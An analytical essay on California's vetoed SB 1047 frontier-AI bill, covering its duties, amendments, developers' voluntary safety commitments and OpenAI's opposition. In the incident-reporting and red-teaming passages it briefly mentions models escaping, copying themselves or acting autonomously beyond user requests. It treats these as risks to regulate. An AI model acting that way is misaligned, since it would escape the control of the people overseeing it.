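# California's SB 1047 as a test of AI developers' stated support for safety rules

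## What did SB 1047 require, and how did it change on its way to the governor?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill to regulate the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually called frontier models. Companies that build these models would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect.

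The bill remains useful evidence about AI developers' support for safety rules. By 2024, most large developers had voluntarily promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety plans. SB 1047 would have made much the same measures legally required, so developers had to decide whether they wanted that. Several objected that the science of AI safety was not ready. How fair that objection was depends a good deal on what the bill required when they made it, because the text changed a lot between March and August.

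SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In California, outside organisations can "sponsor" a bill by helping to shape it and campaigning for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the first committee hearing, lists three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth-led campaign group. Economic Security California Action was interested instead in a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. Its statement when the Senate passed the bill (Economic Security California Action, 2024) focused on that cluster and on technology that serves the public as well as a few companies' profits.

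### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and amended it on March 20, April 8 and April 16. The April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists these amendments and names Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. On May 6 the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the bill to the "suspense file", a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The full Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, and two Assembly committees then voted for it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *CA SB1047* (2024).

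Up to that point, hardly any legislator had voted against the bill. But on August 15, ahead of the session's August 31 deadline, the Assembly Appropriations Committee let it through only with amendments. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called them significant.

Published counts of the final votes differ. For example, Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reports the Assembly vote of August 28 as 41 to 7, while the official record, the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists it as 48 to 16. The counts probably differ because reporters work from the early count and members can change a vote after the roll closes, as several did on other bills that day. The Assembly record also shows that 13 of the 77 members who answered the roll that morning cast no vote on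 SB 1047, though all 77 voted on the next bill.

The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again. It approved the amended version on August 29 by 30 to 9 (Bloomberg Law reported 29 to 9), a much narrower margin than in May. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

### Which models and which harms

The bill's duties applied to "covered models", which the legislature defined using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from its data. Compute is a rough measure of capability, since models trained with more of it have tended to be able to do more. A developer also knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

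The final text, the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The smallest system that met the bill's definition of a "computing cluster", one able to perform 10^20 operations per second, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the compute threshold if it ran continuously at its theoretical maximum. No model known in 2024 had passed that threshold. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the compute threshold every year, while the $100 million floor would stay in the statute, adjusted only for inflation.

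A second rule dealt with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, was treated as having made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Anyone whose fine-tuning fell short of that had no duties, and the original developer was meant to stay responsible for "derivatives" of its model. But in what looks like a drafting error, the final definition of a derivative, read literally, includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used less than the compute limit. A copy fine-tuned for $2 million would then be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer still had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because it had to explain in its safety plan how it tested for the risks of later modifications, expressly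 including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

The bill was concerned only with what it called critical harm. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
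- the same scale of loss from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm caused by a model repeating information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, or harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. It also did not address bias, fraud, deepfakes or lost jobs.

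### What a developer had to do

The bill's main requirement was that developers write a safety and security protocol, or SSP, before training began. The SSP had to set out how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, what protections it would use, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it, and a senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer then had to publish the SSP, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request. If the developer materially changed the SSP, it had 30 days to publish the new version.

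The bill let developers choose how to test their models, but they had to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. It set no passing score that a laboratory would have to know how to measure, which matters for any argument that safety science was too young for such a law.

Before training, the developer also needed cybersecurity that could resist sophisticated attackers and the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

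Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, make the model's actions traceable to it. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rules applied to a company that used a model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

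From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Each year it also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. That statement had to include an estimate of the risk that the plan, even if followed, would not be enough. The developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included theft or escape of the model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

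The bill protected employees, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. They could report a broken rule or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, covered or not, even if their employer had broken no law. Large developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern.

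The bill that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom still regulated companies that rent out computing power. Section 22604 required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, record how the customer paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources. A survey paper lists this section among the provisions removed by the August amendments, but Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, correctly wrote in its August letter to the governor that it remained.

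The bill's provisions for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, were much more tentative than its prominence in the sponsors' statements suggests. They required a 14-person consortium to write a plan for the cluster by January 2026, preferably with the University of California as its host, but only if the legislature first funded the work.

### What the attorney general could do

Under the final bill, only the attorney general could bring a civil action to enforce developers' duties. A developer could be fined for breaching its safety duties only if the breach had caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. Cluster operators and auditors faced far smaller fines, starting at $50,000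 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

The attorney general could also seek damages and, separately, an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An injunction did not require prior harm, so the final bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. However, a company that merely neglected its plan would have faced a court order rather than a fine.

Most disputes would have been about whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of what a prudent party would do in the circumstances. Courts were to consider the quality of the developer's plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The standard would have changed with industry practice, so a company using the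 best methods available in an immature field could have defended itself by showing that it had done so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis by noting that people in the state are already responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. SB 1047 would have added a duty to work out the precautions in advance and put them in writing.

### An example

A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing power to train would pass both thresholds. Before the first training run, its developer would have to secure its systems, build the means to shut the model down, write an SSP, put a senior person in charge of the SSP and publish a redacted copy of it.

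Under SB 1047, before a covered company sells access to a newly trained model, it must run the tests described in its own plan, keep the results, add safeguards and decide whether an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains. If that risk remains, the company may not release the model. Otherwise, it may do so without any official's permission, but it must send the attorney general its first statement of compliance within 30 days of launch. Every year after that, it must review the plan, pay for an audit and file a new statement. If someone steals the model's parameters, the company must report the theft within 72 hours.

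If the company had neglected its security plan and the theft led to a serious attack, the fine could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages would be added to the fine and could be far larger.

A start-up might download this model, assuming the company has made it available, and spend $2 million fine-tuning it for hospitals. The bill would not count the start-up as a "developer", because it has not trained a model costing more than $100 million and its fine-tuning cost well under $10 million. It would not have to write an SSP, hire an auditor or file anything. The same would be true if it spent $50 million training its own model.

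### How the text changed

The March version relied instead on a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to make a catastrophe significantly easier to bring about. It had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model by outside experts. If it could make the determination, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the remaining duties. If it couldn't, it had to adopt safeguards and an SSP before training, then test the trained model and see whether it could make the determination.

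A developer seeking the exemption early had to make a sworn statement about the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, and in 2024 researchers had no dependable way to predict specific abilities in advance. The immaturity of the science was therefore a serious objection to this clause, but a weaker one than critics often suggested, because the determination was optional and perjury requires a knowing falsehood. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also described a safe harbour for good-faith errors. A developer stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

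By the Senate vote in May, the device had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The definition quoted in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* still required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The bill also still included the Frontier Model Division, which would review developers' yearly certifications and publish summaries, according to a companion Digital Policy Alert entry. The final text contains neither the exemption nor the division.

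The changes of late spring and June mainly addressed the concerns of developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because these developers cannot recall downloaded copies, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies in the developer's control. He also set a point at which heavy fine-tuning made a model the responsibility of whoever had done it, and added the $100 million floor. The March version had no dollar figure, and it covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model could be expected to perform about as well as one above that threshold. As training methods improve, cheaper models reach the same performance, so that clause would in time have covered ever smaller firms. Start-ups had good reason to object to it, but their objection no longer applied after June.

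The changes most visible to the industry came in August. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) credited some of them to Anthropic. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had read as demanding something near a guarantee. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community and industry, would approve regulations and guidance written by the Government Operations Agency. Based on a legislative roundup on LexBlog, the last amendments, on August 22, appear to have dealt only with the board's membership.

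| | March | Late spring and June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same |
| Fine-tuned models | No cut-off | Cut-off by computing power | Cut-off by computing power, plus $10 million |
| Exemption | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption in the May text | None |
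| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models |
| Basis of fines | Development cost, excluding labor | Not a focus of the changes | Computing cost, after harm or imminent threat |

A smaller change also favoured developers. The March version required them to implement all "covered guidance", which included standards from the Frontier Model Division and best practices recognised by academics and nonprofits. The August version required them only to consider such guidance. The bill also lost its March requirement that developers and cluster operators publish uniform price schedules.

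Wiener also strengthened parts of the bill. The March text called for audits "as appropriate", while the final text called for an outside audit every year. Developers would now have to publish the SSP, which under the March text went only to the Frontier Model Division. Whistleblowers could also report dangers that broke no rule. And because the exemption was gone, a developer of a covered model could no longer use certification to avoid the main duties, even if it believed the model was harmless.

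## What had the developers promised, and what would show that they meant it?

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, several large developers had spent most of a year telling governments that AI needed oversight. Chief executives had said so to Congress, companies had made joint promises to governments, and a few companies had written their own safety policies.

### What the chief executives asked for

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Answering Senator Kennedy, he also called for specific tests that a model must pass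 before release and independent audits by experts from outside the company and the agency, according to a transcript on HygoNews. He thought this oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the same subcommittee on July 25. His company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI models could supply the hard-to-find steps in producing a biological weapon. Amodei (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that models could then fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years. "Private action is not enough,"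 he told the senators, as Fox News reported.

In 2023, Amodei wanted to require new models to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests", both during development and before release. He accepted that this could slow AI development substantially, and thought that might be necessary. He also wrote that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, far behind that of testing aircraft or cars. He therefore proposed funding research on measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in charge, while Congress set up a binding regime.

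Both men asked for more than SB 1047 would have, since the bill didn't require a licence or a passing score. But they were speaking about federal law, and a company can favour strict national rules and still dislike milder ones in a single state.

### What the companies signed

On July 21, 2023, four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the sixteen.

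OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July text. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking a model in order to find dangerous behaviour. This testing would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to:

- share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments;
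- guard the parameters of unreleased models against theft, including by insiders;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests.

The remaining promises covered matters that SB 1047 did not address, such as labelling AI-generated images, researching bias, and using AI to fight climate change and cancer.

The companies intended these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same clause. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* quotes Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, calling the promises "a bridge to where we need to go". So the companies had agreed to a stopgap, and the government that negotiated it expected law to follow. The companies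 also promised to do safety testing while agreeing that it was "an open area of scientific inquiry".

The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a developer slightly behind the leader could have kept releasing models that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

On May 21, 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of safety commitments, from sixteen companies, at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under the same title (2024). This time the signatories included xAI as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

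Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each promised to publish a framework setting this out by the next summit, in France. The companies could change their methods as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly.

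Some already had such frameworks. In a letter of July 23, 2024, to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from a smaller company, Magic. Anthropic said all four call for checking whether each new generation of models could cause a catastrophe, and for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a risk threshold. It considered the safety and security protocols (SSPs) in SB 1047 "broadly similar in spirit". Anthropic had applied its own policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company that could spend $100 million on training a model. It also admitted that the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. Anthropic mentioned no framework from Meta, Microsoft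 or xAI, which still had months to meet the Seoul deadline.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), broke the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each signatory had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73 and Meta 67. The sixteen companies averaged a little over half. They did worst on protecting model parameters, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

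These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its parameters well but doesn't say so gets the same zero as one that does nothing. The two scorers also disagreed at first on about a quarter of the items, partly because the promises were so vague. But Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so the public could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was keeping them.

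Four major developers also made a more specific promise at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, where they agreed to let the government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### What SB 1047 would have added

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He was largely right about the bill's central duties. The table matches the main promises to the bill's final text. All six companies made the Seoul promises, and all except xAI made the White House ones.

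| Promise | Where made | Clause of SB 1047 | What the clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | White House, Seoul | 22603(b): assess a model before release | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | 22603(a): write and publish an SSP | A plan before training starts, specific enough to check |
| Hold back a model whose risks are too high | Seoul | 22603(c): no release at unreasonable risk | A legal standard in place of the company's own threshold |
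| Protect unreleased parameters | White House, Seoul | 22603(a): cybersecurity before training | Protection suited to sophisticated attackers |
| Share information on dangers with governments | White House, Seoul | 22603(g): report safety incidents | A 72-hour deadline |
| Assign staff and resources to safety | Seoul | 22603(a): name senior people responsible | A yearly signed statement, under 22603(f) |
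| Accept independent audits | Altman's testimony | 22603(e): hire an outside auditor | An audit every year, with a public report |

The Seoul promise went further than the bill in one respect. The companies had said they would not develop a model at all in an extreme case, while section 22603(c) restricted only a model's use and release.

The bill's larger additions were about enforcement. Some of the White House commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Under that voluntary system, a company that dropped a promise risked little more than bad publicity. SB 1047 let California's attorney general sue. A developer could not use a contract to shift liability for its own violations onto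 customers, and courts could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to unreasonably avoid liability. The bill also banned false or materially misleading statements about an SSP where they would violate other state law.

A company could therefore have kept every promise and still opposed the bill without contradicting itself. It had agreed to test its models, but not that the state could sue it over how well it did so. Its promises had not covered penalties, lawsuits or deadlines, so it could consistently object to those. Arguing that testing was premature was much harder to reconcile with a promise to test, especially one made in a document that acknowledged the state of the science.

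### How to tell a sincere appeal to research from a deflective one

When a company cites the state of safety research against a binding rule, its appeal may be sincere or deflective. In a sincere appeal, the research gap is the obstacle, and the company would drop its objection if researchers filled the gap or legislators rewrote the rule to allow for it. A company making a deflective appeal cites the state of the research, or the promise of more, although no research result would change its position.

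An objection can be deflective even if it is true. For example, developers could fairly object to the sworn exemption in the March version of SB 1047 because an untrained model's abilities are hard to predict, but Wiener had removed that exemption by August. A developer that still cited this difficulty against the whole bill would have been saying something true that no longer explained its opposition. It would not necessarily have been lying, because people often don't ask themselves what would change their minds.

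Outsiders cannot observe what a company would do in other circumstances, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Five questions are useful:

1. Does the objection name a clause and a cure? In its July letter Anthropic asked for 15 days to report safety incidents instead of 72 hours, because it thought the short deadline would distract the people handling the incident. A legislator can accept or reject that request. "The field is too young" gives a legislator nothing to amend. It is also irrelevant to clauses such as whistleblower protection, which depend on no research at all.

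2. Does the company say in advance what it would support? If it does, everyone can see a later retreat. Anthropic committed itself to supporting SB 1047 if the legislature made all its proposed changes. If legislators made only some of them, it "may or may not" support the bill. That is a real commitment, but it left Anthropic free to go either way in what was always the likelier case.

3. Does the company's position move when legislators meet its objection? The August amendments make this easy to check, because they removed several of the things developers had complained about most. If a company's complaints disappear from the bill and its opposition stays the same, those complaints were probably not the reason for it. New objections at that stage deserve some suspicion, unless the amendments themselves caused the problem.

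4. Does the company say the same thing through its trade associations and in other legislatures? A firm can speak warmly of regulation under its own name and leave the opposition to an association that it helps to fund. Likewise, a company that tells California to leave the matter to Congress should be asking Congress for comparable duties.

5. Does the position cost the company anything? Companies that want regulation and companies that don't can both make free statements, so these reveal little. Altman's call for licences did not by itself commit OpenAI to anything. Accepting a legal duty, delaying a product or falling out with investors is more informative.

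The third question deserves the most weight because it comes closest to the definition of a sincere objection, which is one that a developer drops once legislators address it. A good answer to the first is the easiest to fake, since a competent lobbyist can keep drafting amendments indefinitely. Bad answers to all five would be hard to explain innocently, though any one of them may have an innocent explanation.

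### A trial on the tobacco industry

The tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s is a useful test of these questions because historians now know much about what the companies did in private. A 1950 article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* had confirmed an association between smoking and lung cancer, and experiments on mice were being widely publicized. On January 4, 1954, fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations responded with a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans.

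In the text, which PBS reprinted, the companies wrote that the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer and that there was "no proof" smoking was one of the causes. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for impartial research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

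The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The firm's head, John Hill, had persuaded the tobacco chief executives that supporting science and using it to sow doubt would serve them better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the plan was to create controversy among scientists by amplifying the sceptics, partly by funding research.

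In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General published a report on the health hazards of smoking, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as one of the tobacco industry's "merchants of doubt". The industry later introduced a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking, in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry used the campaign to reassure politicians that they did not need to regulate, and never meant it to reach parents.

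The Frank Statement does badly on all five questions. The companies did not say what finding they would accept as proof or what they would do if someone produced it, so no particular finding was sure to settle their objection, and they had committed themselves to nothing. Their side was still asking for more evidence after the Surgeon General's report. Hill's private advice contradicted the companies' public statements, and the parents' campaign appeared where legislators were threatening to act.

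The tobacco companies' research programme could have passed for a sacrifice because it cost money, but the doubt it produced helped keep people smoking and protected the companies in court. It is therefore better to ask whether a position costs a company more than it brings in. Spending on safety research, by a tobacco company or an AI developer, does not by itself show that the company would accept a rule based on the results.

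The tobacco case is an easy one, though. In January 1954 a newspaper reader had only the advertisement to go on, and a careful one could have noticed that the companies named no result that would satisfy them. The rest of the evidence took a decade or more to appear, and some of it depended on the industry's internal documents.

The AI developers also differed from the tobacco companies in ways that favour them. The tobacco companies declared their products "not injurious to health", while Altman and Amodei volunteered to the Senate that theirs could be dangerous. Tobacco firms were disputing evidence about an illness that was already killing their customers. In 2024 AI had not caused the kind of catastrophe that SB 1047 addressed, and researchers with no stake in the industry also doubted that they could measure the risk well, so similar arguments from an AI company don't show that it behaved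 as the tobacco companies did. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern of denial and delay in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, but they caution against grouping together everyone who now asks for more evidence on AI.

### Where these questions can mislead

A company that wanted binding rules, such as mandatory safety plans, could still reasonably have opposed the March version of SB 1047 as a bad bill. The first two questions partly allow for this, because such a company could say which bill it would accept. But drafting amendments takes lawyers and policy staff, so Google's failure to propose any would be stronger evidence of insincerity than a start-up's.

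A company's support for regulation needs as much scrutiny as its opposition, because regulation can be good for business. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for one version of this, in which a company backs a rule that hurts it because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget but 5 percent of a $100 million one. Altman's licensing proposal was open to the suspicion that it would protect established companies, since an agency that can refuse licences can keep newcomers out. SB 1047 was less open to that suspicion because its cost threshold spared smaller developers.

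The bill could still have favored some of the companies it covered over others. A developer that already had a safety framework would have spent less to comply than a rival that had to build one from scratch. Anthropic was in that position, by its own account, so its willingness to be bound by an SSP requirement is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. But OpenAI opposed the bill, even though it also had a framework and so had much the same motive to support it. Any such advantage was evidently not enough to decide a company's position.

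An executive may sincerely think that Congress should regulate AI and also know that waiting for Congress will save the company money. The saving does not make the belief false or the argument an evasion. If a company drops its objection once legislators fix the clause it objected to, the objection was sincere, even if the company profited from the fix.

Finally, different people speak for a company at different times. Amodei gave Anthropic's testimony in 2023, and Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter on SB 1047 a year later. Researchers may favour a rule that their employer's lobbyists are fighting, and executives may change their views as a technology or a market develops. Contradictions between a company's statements can therefore come from internal disagreement or a change of mind as well as from bad faith. Similarly, a trade association may oppose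 a bill that one of its members argued for internally, although that member can still say in public that it disagrees.

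## Why did OpenAI oppose the bill and ask for federal rules instead?

On August 21, 2024, a week before the Assembly's final vote on SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon copied in Governor Newsom and the Assembly, and OpenAI emailed the letter to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI's earlier positions had suggested it would support the bill. Altman had asked the US Senate for licences, release tests and outside audits, and the company had signed both sets of voluntary commitments and written its own safety framework.

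Kwon supported "the intent behind some of" the bill's provisions, above all that developers should build and release frontier models safely, but he objected to California requiring it. He argued that catastrophic weapons are a matter of national security that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that companies and engineers would leave the state.

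He objected to the Board of Frontier Models but not to the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had just removed, so he was writing about the amended bill. He proposed no changes to its wording, although legislators were still amending it the next day.

Kwon also cited an August 15 letter in which eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. They had written it before seeing the amendments. In a second letter four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener and the Assembly with adding "flexibility and clarity", though they still saw substantial problems. Kwon cited only the first letter, so he left out that the amendments had met some of the members' concerns, though he did not misrepresent their position.

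### National security and expertise

The bill's safety and security protocols would have covered weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers. Kwon wanted the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the defence and intelligence agencies to handle these risks. He added that decisions about open-weight models are connected to export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

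He had a point about expertise. Governments classify much of what they know about weapons programmes, and a state attorney general would struggle to judge whether a model's answers gave real help to someone building a weapon. But SB 1047 left most of that assessment to the developer and its auditor. The state had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and a court could hear expert witnesses on that.

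A risk to national security can also be a proper subject for state law. California, for example, licenses many users of radioactive materials, although it does so under an agreement with the federal government. That arrangement is closer to what Kwon wanted than SB 1047 was. The bill's other critical harms, such as cyberattacks, fall in areas where states already legislate, including hacking, injury and property damage.

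Wiener replied the same day that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only strengthen national security, in the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Wiener, 2024). He cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Weber was particularly worried that an adversary would steal a powerful model, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. The two endorsements count against the idea that the bill itself endangered national security, though they do not settle whether a state is the best regulator.

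Kwon also warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small number of experts. This was a real drawback, but probably a minor one, because the board would have been small and private auditors would have done much of the checking. Those auditors, however, would have hired from the same pool of experts.

### A patchwork of laws and an exodus of companies

Companies that sell the same model in every state have good reason to want a single set of rules. If several states wrote their own versions of SB 1047, a developer might have to file different reports on different deadlines and defend the same safety plan before several attorneys general.

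Wiener's favourite precedent, California's 2018 data privacy law, gives this worry some support. The state passed it after years of federal inaction, and he presented it as proof that California could lead. Many other states have since passed their own privacy laws, and Congress has still not replaced them with a national one.

However, Kwon invited states to legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, where fifty legislatures could produce just as much of a patchwork. His patchwork argument therefore depended on his national security argument, because only that explained why frontier models should be treated differently. The state laws he invited would often regulate employers and online platforms more than model developers.

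He also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said are regulated mainly by the federal government. The internet was an awkward example, since California had legislated on privacy, social media and net neutrality because Congress had not. Wiener (2024) had pointed this out ten days earlier in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, a letter to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

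Kwon quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, but he did not take up her scientific objections to the bill. Moving would not have freed a company from the bill, which applied to any covered developer doing business in the state. Withholding a model might have, but Wiener noted that to escape the bill completely, a company would have to give up all its business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

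Kwon said that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". But a covered developer in Texas with Californian customers would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco, so it is hard to see what opportunity the bill would have created there. The Digital Insider reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. If so, some people at the company may have taken the threat of departures seriously. The pause could equally have been a way to put pressure on legislators, and it would not have exempted OpenAI from any of the bill's duties.

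### Was Wiener right that OpenAI criticised no provision?

Kwon's letter named the SSPs, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models, and argued that state bodies should not have these responsibilities. Enforcement was a large part of what SB 1047 added to the voluntary commitments, so Kwon was objecting to something important in the bill. Wiener's best-known reply, which news reports repeated, was therefore not quite fair in saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill".

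Wiener was right in a narrower sense. Kwon did not say that any of the developer's duties was unworkable, for example because the 72-hour deadline was too short, the audits were too expensive or "reasonable care" was too vague. But Wiener also inferred that OpenAI appeared to accept the bill's core duties as "reasonable and implementable". That goes too far, because a company that thinks a state should not be setting these rules has no need to go through the bill clause by clause.

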